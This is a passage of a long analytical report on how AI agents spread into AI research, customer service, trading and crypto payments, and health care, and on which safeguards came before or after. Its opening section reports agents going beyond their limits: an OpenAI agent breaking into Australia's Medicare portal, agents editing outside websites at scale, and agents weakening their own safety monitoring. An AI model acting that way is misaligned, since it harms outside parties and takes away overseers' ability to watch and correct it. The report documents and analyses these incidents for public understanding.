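The last case came to light within ten days, which could mean that the new monitoring works. The apparently faster detection may also partly reflect which cases have been found so far, because an October incident that takes two months to find would not yet be on the list.

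OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

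OpenAI recorded the breach no more than 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It took another 29 days to tell the agency responsible, Services Australia, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there opened the email the next day, but nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

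Outsiders found some cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI said it had not announced the incident because it was similar to others it had shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In September, researchers counted at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

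The public record depends heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a careful company can look worse than a secretive one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

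### Is this the clearest case?

AI research looks like the clearest example of autonomous AI entering a domain with very high returns and little outside oversight before safeguards were in place. At OpenAI, agents' running time passed researchers' working time this summer, and important safeguards were added afterwards.

One reply is that the companies that build agents are best placed to watch them, because they have the best monitoring tools and an agent that tampers with their systems can ruin their own research. This argument has some merit. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, which few other companies could have done on that scale, and it lost two weeks of training on its most important models because of the attack on Hugging Face.

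But OpenAI was already monitoring its coding agents before the summer, and it had not extended that monitoring to all of its training and testing. A company also has less incentive to monitor its agents when they harm someone else. OpenAI had a strong reason to repair its own research systems at once, but it lost little by waiting 29 days to warn Services Australia, whose portal remained vulnerable in the meantime.

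The companies also judge their own risk. After the Hugging Face attack, an expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's safety policy, the models had crossed its "critical" threshold. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it would publish a report after its review.

A better objection is that agents would probably have arrived early even with more outside oversight, because much AI research is software work with automatic tests. People also still choose research priorities and decide which models to release. The evidence for a gap in safeguards is strongest for training and testing runs that nobody watched closely, and weaker for agents that researchers direct all day.

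OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on September 6 that no lab had solved alignment (making models act as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that pausing alone would mainly change which company leads. Both positions fit Pinter's model, in which each firm treats the shared risk as unaffected by its own choices. OpenAI now wants the law to make AI companies publicly track how far they have automated their own research.

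## Customer service

Wages do not decide the order in which domains get AI agents. Agents reached customer service early, even though its millions of workers earn far less than the few people who do AI research. By February 2024, a chatbot was handling two thirds of customer service chats at the Swedish payments company Klarna, according to Fortune (2024). Most coding tools at that time still waited for a programmer to accept each suggestion.

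### Many similar cases at a known price

The return on automating customer service comes from volume. A large company answers the same questions thousands of times a week and knows roughly what each answer costs. A forum post, *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, puts the cost of a call handled by a person at $2 to $10. Intercom charges $0.99 for each chat or email case its AI agent, Fin, resolves and $1.99 for each phone case. At those prices, Fin saves between one cent and about $8 on each phone call.

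Calls cost least where wages are low, so a firm seeking profit would replace staff in rich countries first and might not replace offshore staff at all. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with AI will cost over $3, more than it costs with many offshore workers. It expects AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices and customers to bring AI agents harder cases. The forecast is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in the cost of running AI models, although Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling.

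### Investors paid for growth

Wright and colleagues report that PitchBook's software analyst ranked customer service first among the areas to invest in because the savings are simple to measure. The analyst also judged that AI companies gained more market share there in 2025 than in any other area of business software.

Two of the best-funded companies are Sierra, co-founded by OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, and Decagon. These are the larger rounds that Sacra, a research firm, lists for Sierra, together with the round that Decagon (2026) announced in January:

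| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | October 2024 | $175 million | $4.5 billion |
| Sierra | September 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion |
| Decagon | January 2026 | $250 million | $4.5 billion |
| Sierra | May 2026 | $950 million | $15.8 billion |

Investors valued Sierra at about 105 times its annual recurring revenue, which was $150 million in May according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026). Decagon's multiple was about 129 if its revenue was still the $35 million that Sacra's *Decagon* estimates for October 2025, and lower if its revenue had grown by January. The multiple for Cursor's maker was 29. Both customer service companies already had large clients, but investors were paying for sales much further in the future than they were with Cursor's maker.

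Customer service took 3.5% of the money raised by the 15 AI subsectors that PitchBook's analysts picked, or 9% if developers of general-purpose models are excluded. PitchBook's figures do not separate agents from other AI, so customer service's share of agent funding in 2025 or 2026 cannot be calculated from them. Sierra and Decagon together raised $1.2 billion in the first five months of 2026, more per month than all US companies in the field had averaged from 2022 to October 2025.

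### What happened to quality

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study, followed about 5,000 support workers as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained the most (also noted in *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, The Straits Times, 2026). The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. A person still decided what to send, so the result does not show how well an AI agent does alone.

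Klarna has published figures for a chatbot working alone. When it announced the first results, the company claimed that the bot did the work of 700 full-time staff and would add $40 million to that year's profit. It also reported that chats took two minutes on average, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The shorter chats are weak evidence that the bot solved customers' problems, because some customers may have left without an answer. The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since a customer whose problem remains has a reason to come back.

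Klarna had also laid off staff and paused hiring, and it later returned to human customer service, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, now thinks customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna reversed its attempt to do without people but kept the AI agent, though accounts of this episode often treat it as a failure of AI. Customer Experience Dive reported that Siemiatkowski told investors the agent did the work of 853 people by November 2025 and had saved $60 million. All of these numbers come from Klarna, which had been preparing to sell shares to the public.

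Few other firms went as far. Only a fifth of the 321 customer service leaders in an October 2025 Gartner survey had cut staff because of AI, according to National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI*. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for cuts will rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. A firm can rehire people and expand its AI agent at the same time, as Klarna did.

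### Call centre jobs

Layoffs are a poor measure of automation in this industry because US contact centres lose 30 to 45% of their staff every year, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), so a firm can shrink quickly by not replacing people who leave. The magazine cites official figures showing that the number of US customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000.

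The worldwide fall is larger. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce data firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in high-income countries, as one would expect from the prices above if AI were the cause.

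Revelio's strongest evidence that AI played a part comes from middle-income countries. Call centre employment there used to rise and fall with other office work. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slump cannot explain the difference. Other causes, such as better self-service websites, still could. Of the workers in these countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

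Employment in the Philippines seems to contradict the claim that AI is displacing customer service workers. Contact centres and related services there employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million, and the industry's association expects 1.73 million in 2026, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The association concludes that AI has not displaced workers.

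Both sets of figures can be right. A worldwide total can fall while one low-cost country gains work, especially if firms in rich countries move calls offshore as well as automating them. The Philippine category also includes accounting and human resources work, not just call centres. Job growth also does not rule out displacement, because hiring might have been faster without AI.

*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July the association for the whole Philippine outsourcing industry cut its 2028 forecast from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end is below the 1.9 million employed in 2025. Ammachchi attributes the slowdown partly to automation and partly to clients who now pay for results instead of hours. But the original forecast would have required growth of 9.6% a year, more than twice the 2025 rate, so the cut also corrects for earlier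 optimism.

### Who gains when a customer gives up

Customer service software used to be sold by the seat, with a licence fee for each member of staff. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* points out that a vendor that charges this way loses revenue if its AI does the work of those staff. Sierra instead charges for completed tasks, and usually charges nothing when a case goes to a person. Intercom and the customer service software maker Zendesk also charge by result, but they count results differently.

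| What happens | Intercom's Fin | Zendesk, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers and the customer is satisfied | Charge | Charge, after 72 quiet hours and a check by an AI model |
| The customer gets an answer, gives up and leaves | Charge | Charge only if the AI check finds the case resolved |
| The customer asks for a person | No charge | No charge |
| The firm's own procedure ends in a handover | Charge | No charge |

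Suppose a firm using Fin has 1,000 customer chats. Fin solves 600 of them, 250 go to a person because the customer asks for one, and 150 end when the customer leaves after an unhelpful answer. Intercom charges $0.99 for each of the 750 chats that don't reach a person, or $742.50. If a person costs $5 a chat, the firm also pays its staff $1,250, for a total of $1,992.50. If the 150 customers who left had reached a person instead, the firm would have paid Intercom $594 and its staff $2,000, for a total of $2,594.

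Each customer who gives up saves the firm $4.01 and earns Intercom $0.99. If Intercom charged $0.99 for every conversation instead, it would earn the same whether or not the customer gave up, and the firm would save the full $5. Pricing per resolution moves about a fifth of the gain from the firm to Intercom, which designs the agent and its default settings. The firm still has the larger incentive to keep customers from reaching its staff, and it has that incentive under any pricing.

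The same pricing rewards vendors for solving cases, since they earn nothing when the customer insists on a person. By default, Fin also hands the conversation to a person, without charge, when it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. These rules don't cover customers who hide their annoyance or phone the company instead. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, a case counts as resolved if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer.

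Zendesk's check is a better protection because silence alone does not trigger the charge. However, the AI model processes only the text of the conversation, so it can detect that an answer missed the question but may not detect that a confident answer was false.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to attend a grandmother's funeral and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Checks of the text, like Zendesk's, would probably have counted the conversation as resolved, since the customer got a clear answer and had no reason to ask again.

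Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one against the other. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

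The ruling made the airline cover the customer's loss, but it does not bind other courts, and it helps only people who bring a claim. Suppose 1,000 customers had received the same wrong answer and 1% of them had gone to the tribunal. The airline would have paid about C$8,100, just over 1% of the customers' C$651,000 in losses. Few people spend months pursuing a few hundred dollars, and most customer service errors cost less than that.

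Some errors make the firm money. The shop in the refund example paid $40 for every mistake, but a shop that wrongly refuses a refund keeps the $40 unless the customer objects. A firm is likely to notice an overly generous agent sooner than an overly strict one. Bad reviews and lost customers counteract this, most strongly where customers can easily switch to a competitor.

### A right to reach a person

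Later rules deal with access to staff more than with wrong answers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a way to contact them that is not fully automated. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 stops large companies from making automated systems the only way to reach them. In the US, the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill would let callers ask for a person in the country. Its main purpose, however, is to discourage offshoring, and the Federal Communications Commission has proposals with the same aim.

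Rules like these would change the sums above, because firms would save less from customers who give up if everyone who wanted a person could easily reach one. Gartner expects regulatory changes to increase the volume of staff-assisted service by 30% by 2028.

### Which safeguards came first

Customer service already had one safeguard when firms introduced AI agents, since human staff could take over a case. Firms also have a financial reason to limit what an agent may refund, because they pay for excessive refunds. Protections that mainly benefit customers came later.

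| Safeguard | Start | Before or after autonomous use? |
|---|---|---|
| Company liable for its chatbot's wrong answer, in one Canadian tribunal | February 2024 | After the customer's loss |
| Klarna's return to human customer service | 2025 | After layoffs and a hiring pause |
| Legal right to a person at large companies in Spain | Law passed December 2025 | After |
| Zendesk's current rules, with no charge for unverified resolutions | May 2026 | After |

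Salesforce's *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders*, a survey across all sectors, found a similar sequence. Firms that had deployed agents had on average two forms of oversight, such as live monitoring or rules for handing over cases, before launch and added three afterwards. Those with lighter oversight saw a positive return after 7.2 months, compared with 9.3 months for the others. But 32% of firms with below-average oversight had learned that an agent was exceeding its limits only after a serious error, compared with 18% of those with more. Salesforce sells agents and the firms reported their own results, but the finding does not help a seller make deployment look easy.

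The delay has mattered less in customer service than it might elsewhere, because most mistakes there are small and a firm can correct them once it finds them. That is changing as the same products take on other work. Sierra's agents have moved from tracking orders and resetting passwords to handling mortgage applications and insurance claims, according to CMSWire. A customer who gives up on an insurance claim may lose thousands of dollars, far more than one who gives up on a late parcel. Sierra agrees with each client in advance what counts as a completed task, so those contracts will determine whether Sierra gets paid when a claimant gives up.

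## Trading and payments in cryptocurrency and in banks

Placing a trade or sending a payment is much the same task in cryptocurrency as at a bank or stockbroker, but regulators supervise cryptocurrency very differently. Finance therefore allows a comparison of similar tasks under different supervision, which customer service does not. Programs also traded shares on their own for years before AI agents existed.

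### Automated trading and the Knight Capital failure

Automated share trading spread because faster trading was more profitable. A program that reacts to a price change before its rivals gets the trade, and it costs less than employing a team of traders. By 2011, the US brokerage Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

On August 1, 2012, one of Knight Capital's programs lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped that function once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part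 of the program and never retested the function.

In July 2012, Knight added new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, the eighth server received 212 orders, ran the old function and kept sending small orders because it didn't record that the original orders had already been filled. Staff then removed the new code from the seven updated servers, so they ran the old function too.

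Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. The router made 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Nobody can approve trades at that rate, so a computer has to enforce a limit before an order leaves the firm.

Knight's limits could not stop an order. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit that Knight had not linked to the router. The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever watched it had to know them already. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them.

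The *market access rule*, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and began to apply in July 2011, already covered this kind of failure. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous, and it requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but they had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

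Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Replit, Amazon and Railway later responded just as narrowly when their coding agents failed.

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and trading limits. The case was the SEC's first under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). In 2014, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which sets testing and backup requirements for exchanges and clearing houses but does not cover brokers like Knight.

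The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades, and some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have while others got better ones. But Knight bore most of the damage, and it still lacked the control that would have saved the firm. Making firms pay for errors gives them a reason to buy safeguards only if they foresee the errors.

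### How an agent holds cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency wallet depends on a secret number called a private key. The owner signs a transfer with this key, and the network checks the signature and records the transfer on a shared ledger, the blockchain. The network does not check the signer's identity or reasons, and nobody can cancel a transfer once the network has confirmed it.

An agent controls a wallet if it can get transfers signed. The simplest and riskiest method is to give it the key. A safer one is to keep the key in a separate signing service that blocks transfers above a set amount or to unknown addresses. In a third arrangement, an exchange holds the coins and the agent trades through the user's account there. None of these requires a bank to open an account for the agent, so deploying the agent requires almost no approval.

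In March 2026, Trust Wallet, owned by Binance founder Changpeng Zhao, released a kit that lets AI agents carry out transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets, according to the OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026).

In August, Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a user's account. It has no built-in loss limits, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), so users must limit their own risk by giving the agent a separate subaccount with capped funds. A user with $10,000 at the exchange risks all of it by connecting the whole account, but only $500 by giving the agent a $500 subaccount. The OECD entry is an AI-written summary from its monitor of AI incidents, so it is more reliable on what launched than on how the product works in detail.

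Binance was more cautious with AI Pro, an earlier and less independent assistant. The company says, and MEXC repeats, that it keeps the money the AI manages separate from the user's main account and screens outside apps before installation.

Irreversible payments should make people check agents more closely. Suppose an agent pays $2,000 invoices and sends 0.5% of the payments to the wrong recipient. If nobody can reverse the payments, the expected loss is $10 an invoice, so a $5 check that catches every error is worthwhile. If the bank can recover 80% of misdirected money, the expected loss falls to $2 and the check costs more than it saves. On checking costs alone, cryptocurrency should be one of the last places where people let agents pay unsupervised.

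Cryptocurrency trading had one of the highest autonomy scores in Anthropic's February study. Traders risk their own money and need nobody's permission to do so. The markets never close, so approving each trade is also tiring.

It is hard to tell how much money AI agents trade or hold. A blockchain shows which key signed a transfer but not whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent used the key. Anthropic's usage records are also inconclusive.

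Attackers have already tried to exploit the AI tools around these wallets. According to ThreatCluster's *New Claude-Based Malware Targets Crypto Developers via NPM Packages*, a North Korean group published harmless-looking software packages as bait for AI coding assistants and hid the malware in a second layer of packages. One malicious package got into an open-source cryptocurrency trading project and gave the attackers access to users' wallets. ThreatCluster compiles other outlets' security reports, so its account is second-hand. If it is right, users could have lost money even if their trading agent made no bad trades.

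### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, nearly 14 times what Knight lost. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the incident report that Binance published five days later. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed them for a job at a company that didn't exist. After several rounds, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they sent a coding test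 that contained malware.

The attackers first used AI on October 20, when they took control of two wallet developers' systems through the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers. Within four minutes, they drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other coins.

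The outside security firm Blockaid detected the outflow from Binance's main Ethereum wallet in under two minutes, according to its analysis, which FintecDaily republished in Chinese as *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). By then, a single transaction had taken about $2.5 billion. Monitoring after the fact works tolerably well for code and customer service, but it comes too late for a payment that nobody can reverse.

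Some of the money was recoverable because Tether and Circle can freeze the stablecoins they issue, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of a dollar. Blockaid estimates that the two companies froze about $2.4 billion within two hours. Ether and similar coins have no issuer that can freeze them. By November 3, investigators and companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

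Blockaid and Binance disagree about how the attackers got transfers signed. Blockaid concluded that the attackers had a copy of the wallet's private key. In its October 30 *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence of a leaked key and suspected that an engineer's compromised laptop had given the attackers a way to submit withdrawals. In both accounts, the network accepted the transfers because the signatures were valid.

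Commentators also disagree about how much AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who wrote software by giving instructions to AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says that none of the other steps required an AI model. Those steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission to deploy code.

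Others worry more about attackers using AI. Zhao told the Oxford Union that cryptocurrency companies suffer three or four hacks a day as AI helps the hackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Roberts expects AI to make such thefts much worse (2026, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*).

Segal's reading fits the published timeline best. The attackers had broken into two engineers' computers before they touched the AI tool, and they had months to find another way to the wallet developers. The theft would have failed if the signing service had required a second person to approve very large or unusual withdrawals. The AI tool mattered because, like the coding agent that erased PocketOS's database, it had enough access to do serious damage once something went wrong. But the theft was not an autonomous agent's mistake, and it does not measure the risk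 of letting agents trade.

Binance promised to use its emergency fund and its own money to cover every loss. Its private harm is therefore about $3.45 billion after subtracting the frozen funds, and customers should lose nothing. That protection depends on Binance being rich enough to keep its promise, and customers of a smaller exchange might not have been fully repaid.

### What brokers may let agents do

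The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees, regulates US brokers. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, notes that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It lists risks of agents, such as exceeding their authority or reasoning in ways that are hard to trace. It recommends that firms consider where a person should approve an agent's actions, but does not require such approval. At the time, brokers mostly used generative AI to summarise documents.

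In January 2026, FINRA described brokers' use of AI agents as early practical deployment. The agents that brokers were beginning to explore ranged from those for customer service and fraud detection to those that devise trading strategies and execute the trades "with varying levels of human oversight" (Ruppert, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*).

By December, a quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA's newest report suggests that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-changing systems altogether, log everything they do and decide in advance who can shut them down. These are only suggestions, but a firm that ignored them and then lost customers' money would have to explain itself to its examiner. Few firms had clear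 rules of their own for human oversight of AI by August, according to Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*.

FINRA is now more cautious about AI agents than regulators are about ordinary trading programs, which have placed orders unaided for decades. This is because engineers can test a fixed program against a known set of rules, whereas an agent may respond to a new situation in a way that nobody anticipated. Fixed programs can also behave in ways their owners don't expect, as Knight Capital's did.

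Some brokers already let agents trade for ordinary investors. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to explain the agency's position on this, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Regulated markets have an advantage here because the market access rule applies to an agent's orders as it does to anyone else's. But the rule targets orders that are too large or plainly mistaken, so it would not stop an agent from losing a customer's savings through many small, valid but foolish trades. The default settings of Binance's Agent OS would not prevent this either.

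### When an agent pays by card

Investors expect agents to do a lot of shopping, and by PitchBook's count they have put about twice as much into payment systems for agents as into AI for customer service. Payment companies earn a small fee on each purchase, so the return comes from volume.

Card payments are much easier to undo than cryptocurrency transfers, because a customer can dispute a charge and the bank can take the money back from the merchant. US law also limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but that protection was designed for charges made by a thief or a stranger, not by the cardholder's own AI agent.

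Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a $60 pair of shoes and it buys ten pairs. A charge is legally unauthorised only if whoever made it had no authority to use the card, and this customer deliberately gave the agent the card. If the purchase counts as authorised, the customer may owe $600 unless the merchant accepts a return. Otherwise, the merchant or the bank bears most of the cost of a mistake that neither made. In either case, the company that built the agent pays nothing unless a contract or a court requires it to.

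A spending limit solves much of this problem. With a $100 cap on the card, the agent could have bought only one pair. The bank can enforce the cap with almost no effort and without trusting the agent, whereas checking whether the shoes were a sensible choice is harder.

### Did weaker oversight bring autonomy sooner?

| Safeguard | Start | Before or after autonomous use? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits on brokers' orders in the US | July 2011 | After trading programs had spread, before AI agents |
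| Outside review of Knight's controls | October 2013 | After the loss |
| Separate funds for Binance's AI Pro | Part of the product, 2026 | With the launch, by Binance's account |
| Loss limits in Binance's Agent OS | None built in at launch, August 2026 | Left to each user |
| FINRA's advice to keep agents out of trading and payments | December 2026 | After some brokers had let agents trade |

Share trading is evidence against a simple link between weak oversight and early autonomy. Programs were trading on their own in one of the world's most closely supervised markets before bitcoin existed. Profit explains this better, as does a computer's ability to check an order's size and price instantly. But the market access rule, which requires such checks, took effect only after automated trading had become routine, and Knight's failure showed that even then the checks did not always work.

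The evidence from AI agents supports the link more strongly but is still thin. Cryptocurrency companies sell agents that can move money with few limits, while FINRA advises brokers against giving agents any such access. Financial firms also lagged in deploying agents in KPMG's survey. But some brokers let agents trade too, and no dates show that cryptocurrency was years ahead. Oversight seems to have had a clearer effect on agents' limits than on when they arrived.

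Cryptocurrency is also easier than banks for software to use, regardless of regulation. A program can create a wallet in a fraction of a second, but it can't show a passport to open a bank account. Part of cryptocurrency's head start may therefore come from convenience rather than weak oversight.

These sums are inconclusive. The two largest losses here, Knight's and Binance's, came from a faulty conventional program and a theft, respectively. The amount that agents themselves trade is unknown. Most of the known risk falls on people who chose to let an agent trade with their money, so cryptocurrency is a poor test of what happens when an agent's errors harm other people.

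## Health care paperwork and clinical decisions

Hospitals and health insurers use AI for tasks ranging from writing up a visit to renewing a prescription. These tasks involve much the same organisations and professions, so comparing them helps to separate the effects of profit, approval rules and ease of checking. Patients rarely choose the software but bear the consequences of many of its errors, unlike traders who connect an agent to their own cryptocurrency account.

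### Paperwork got most of the spending

Health care organisations spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 total, according to HealthExec's *Spending skyrockets* (2025). Note-taking tools took $600 million. Another $450 million went on coding and billing software, which translates a visit into the standard codes that determine what an insurer pays. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems’ AI budget, by category* gives the breakdown for health systems, the organisations that run hospitals:

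| Use | Health systems' AI spending, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Note-taking | $475 million |
| Coding and billing | $400 million |
| Communication with patients | $70 million |
| Dealings with insurers | $50 million |
| Prior approval requests | $50 million |

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, counted only generative AI built for health care, in six mostly administrative categories. Its total leaves out software that reads scans and general chatbots that doctors consult, so its figures do not establish that diagnosis lagged behind.

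In Bain & Company's 2025 survey, *Healthcare AI investment focusing on hard dollar returns and clinical workflows*, the four most common uses of AI among providers all related to billing: note-taking, improving records, medical coding and prior approval. About one provider in five had fully rolled out note-taking tools, and another two in five were piloting them. Bain attributes billing's lead to its repetitive, rule-based work and its direct financial return. According to a July 2026 commentary in AJMC, organisations still favoured administrative work, where the burden is high and results are measurable.

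Hospitals can easily measure their own gain, such as a fall in rejected claims. Checking whether each billing code matched what the doctor did is harder, and if a code is too high, the insurer or the patient overpays.

### Note-taking tools

An *ambient scribe* records a visit and drafts a note for the patient's record. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and can check it fairly easily because they were in the room. The tool is widely used but not very autonomous, since nothing enters the record until a person accepts it.

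In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. These include software for hospital administration and, under certain conditions, for electronic patient records, provided it does not interpret the records to diagnose or treat. A tool that only transcribes and summarises a visit can therefore reach hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption depends on the software's purpose rather than the harm an error could cause, so it can cover a tool even though a wrong dose in its notes could mislead the next doctor who reads them.

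The time saved looks smaller in studies with better comparisons. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that AI scribes cut documentation time by 69% in simulated primary care visits. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that they saved 72.6 seconds a visit, or 28%, across 10,336 real emergency department visits. That second study did not assign the tool at random, so the doctors and visits that used it may have differed from the rest.

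*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a larger comparison that included 3,442 doctors. Scribe users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit, but non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Subtracting the non-users' decrease leaves a saving of about 12 seconds a visit.

A randomised trial in *NEJM AI* assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to neither. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the doctors without a scribe, while DAX made no clear difference. Both tools improved doctors' well-being scores, according to the review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. The review also covers a study of several hospitals, in which scribes saved 13.4 minutes of record-keeping per eight hours of scheduled patient time and doctors saw about half an extra patient a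 week.

Half an extra patient a week brings in about $3,400 a year, assuming $150 a visit and 46 working weeks. More detailed notes could bring in more. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays roughly $40 more for a moderately complex office visit than for a simpler one. If a doctor has 80 visits a week and better notes move 5% of them up one level, income rises by about $7,400 a year. Some of that might correct earlier underbilling and some might be overcharging. Evidence on how scribes affect billing is thin, but *Healthcare AI Adoption is 2.2X Faster Than the Broader Economy* (Pennic, 2025) reports that insurers already worry that providers' AI will increase the volume and cost of claims.

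AI scribes also invent and omit information. In an experiment by Asgari and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, doctors checked almost 13,000 sentences in notes that an AI model had written from consultations. They judged 1.47% to be invented. The experiment tested a general-purpose model rather than a product on sale, and it did not measure how many errors a busy doctor would correct before signing.

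By the time the randomised results appeared, one large health system had used AI scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months (*Beyond human ears*). If one visit in 1,000 had left a harmful error in the record, 2,500 patients would have been affected.

### When the insurer decides

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare that private insurers run. The government pays them a largely fixed amount for each member, so refusing care generally saves them money. The patient then has to pay for the care or go without it.

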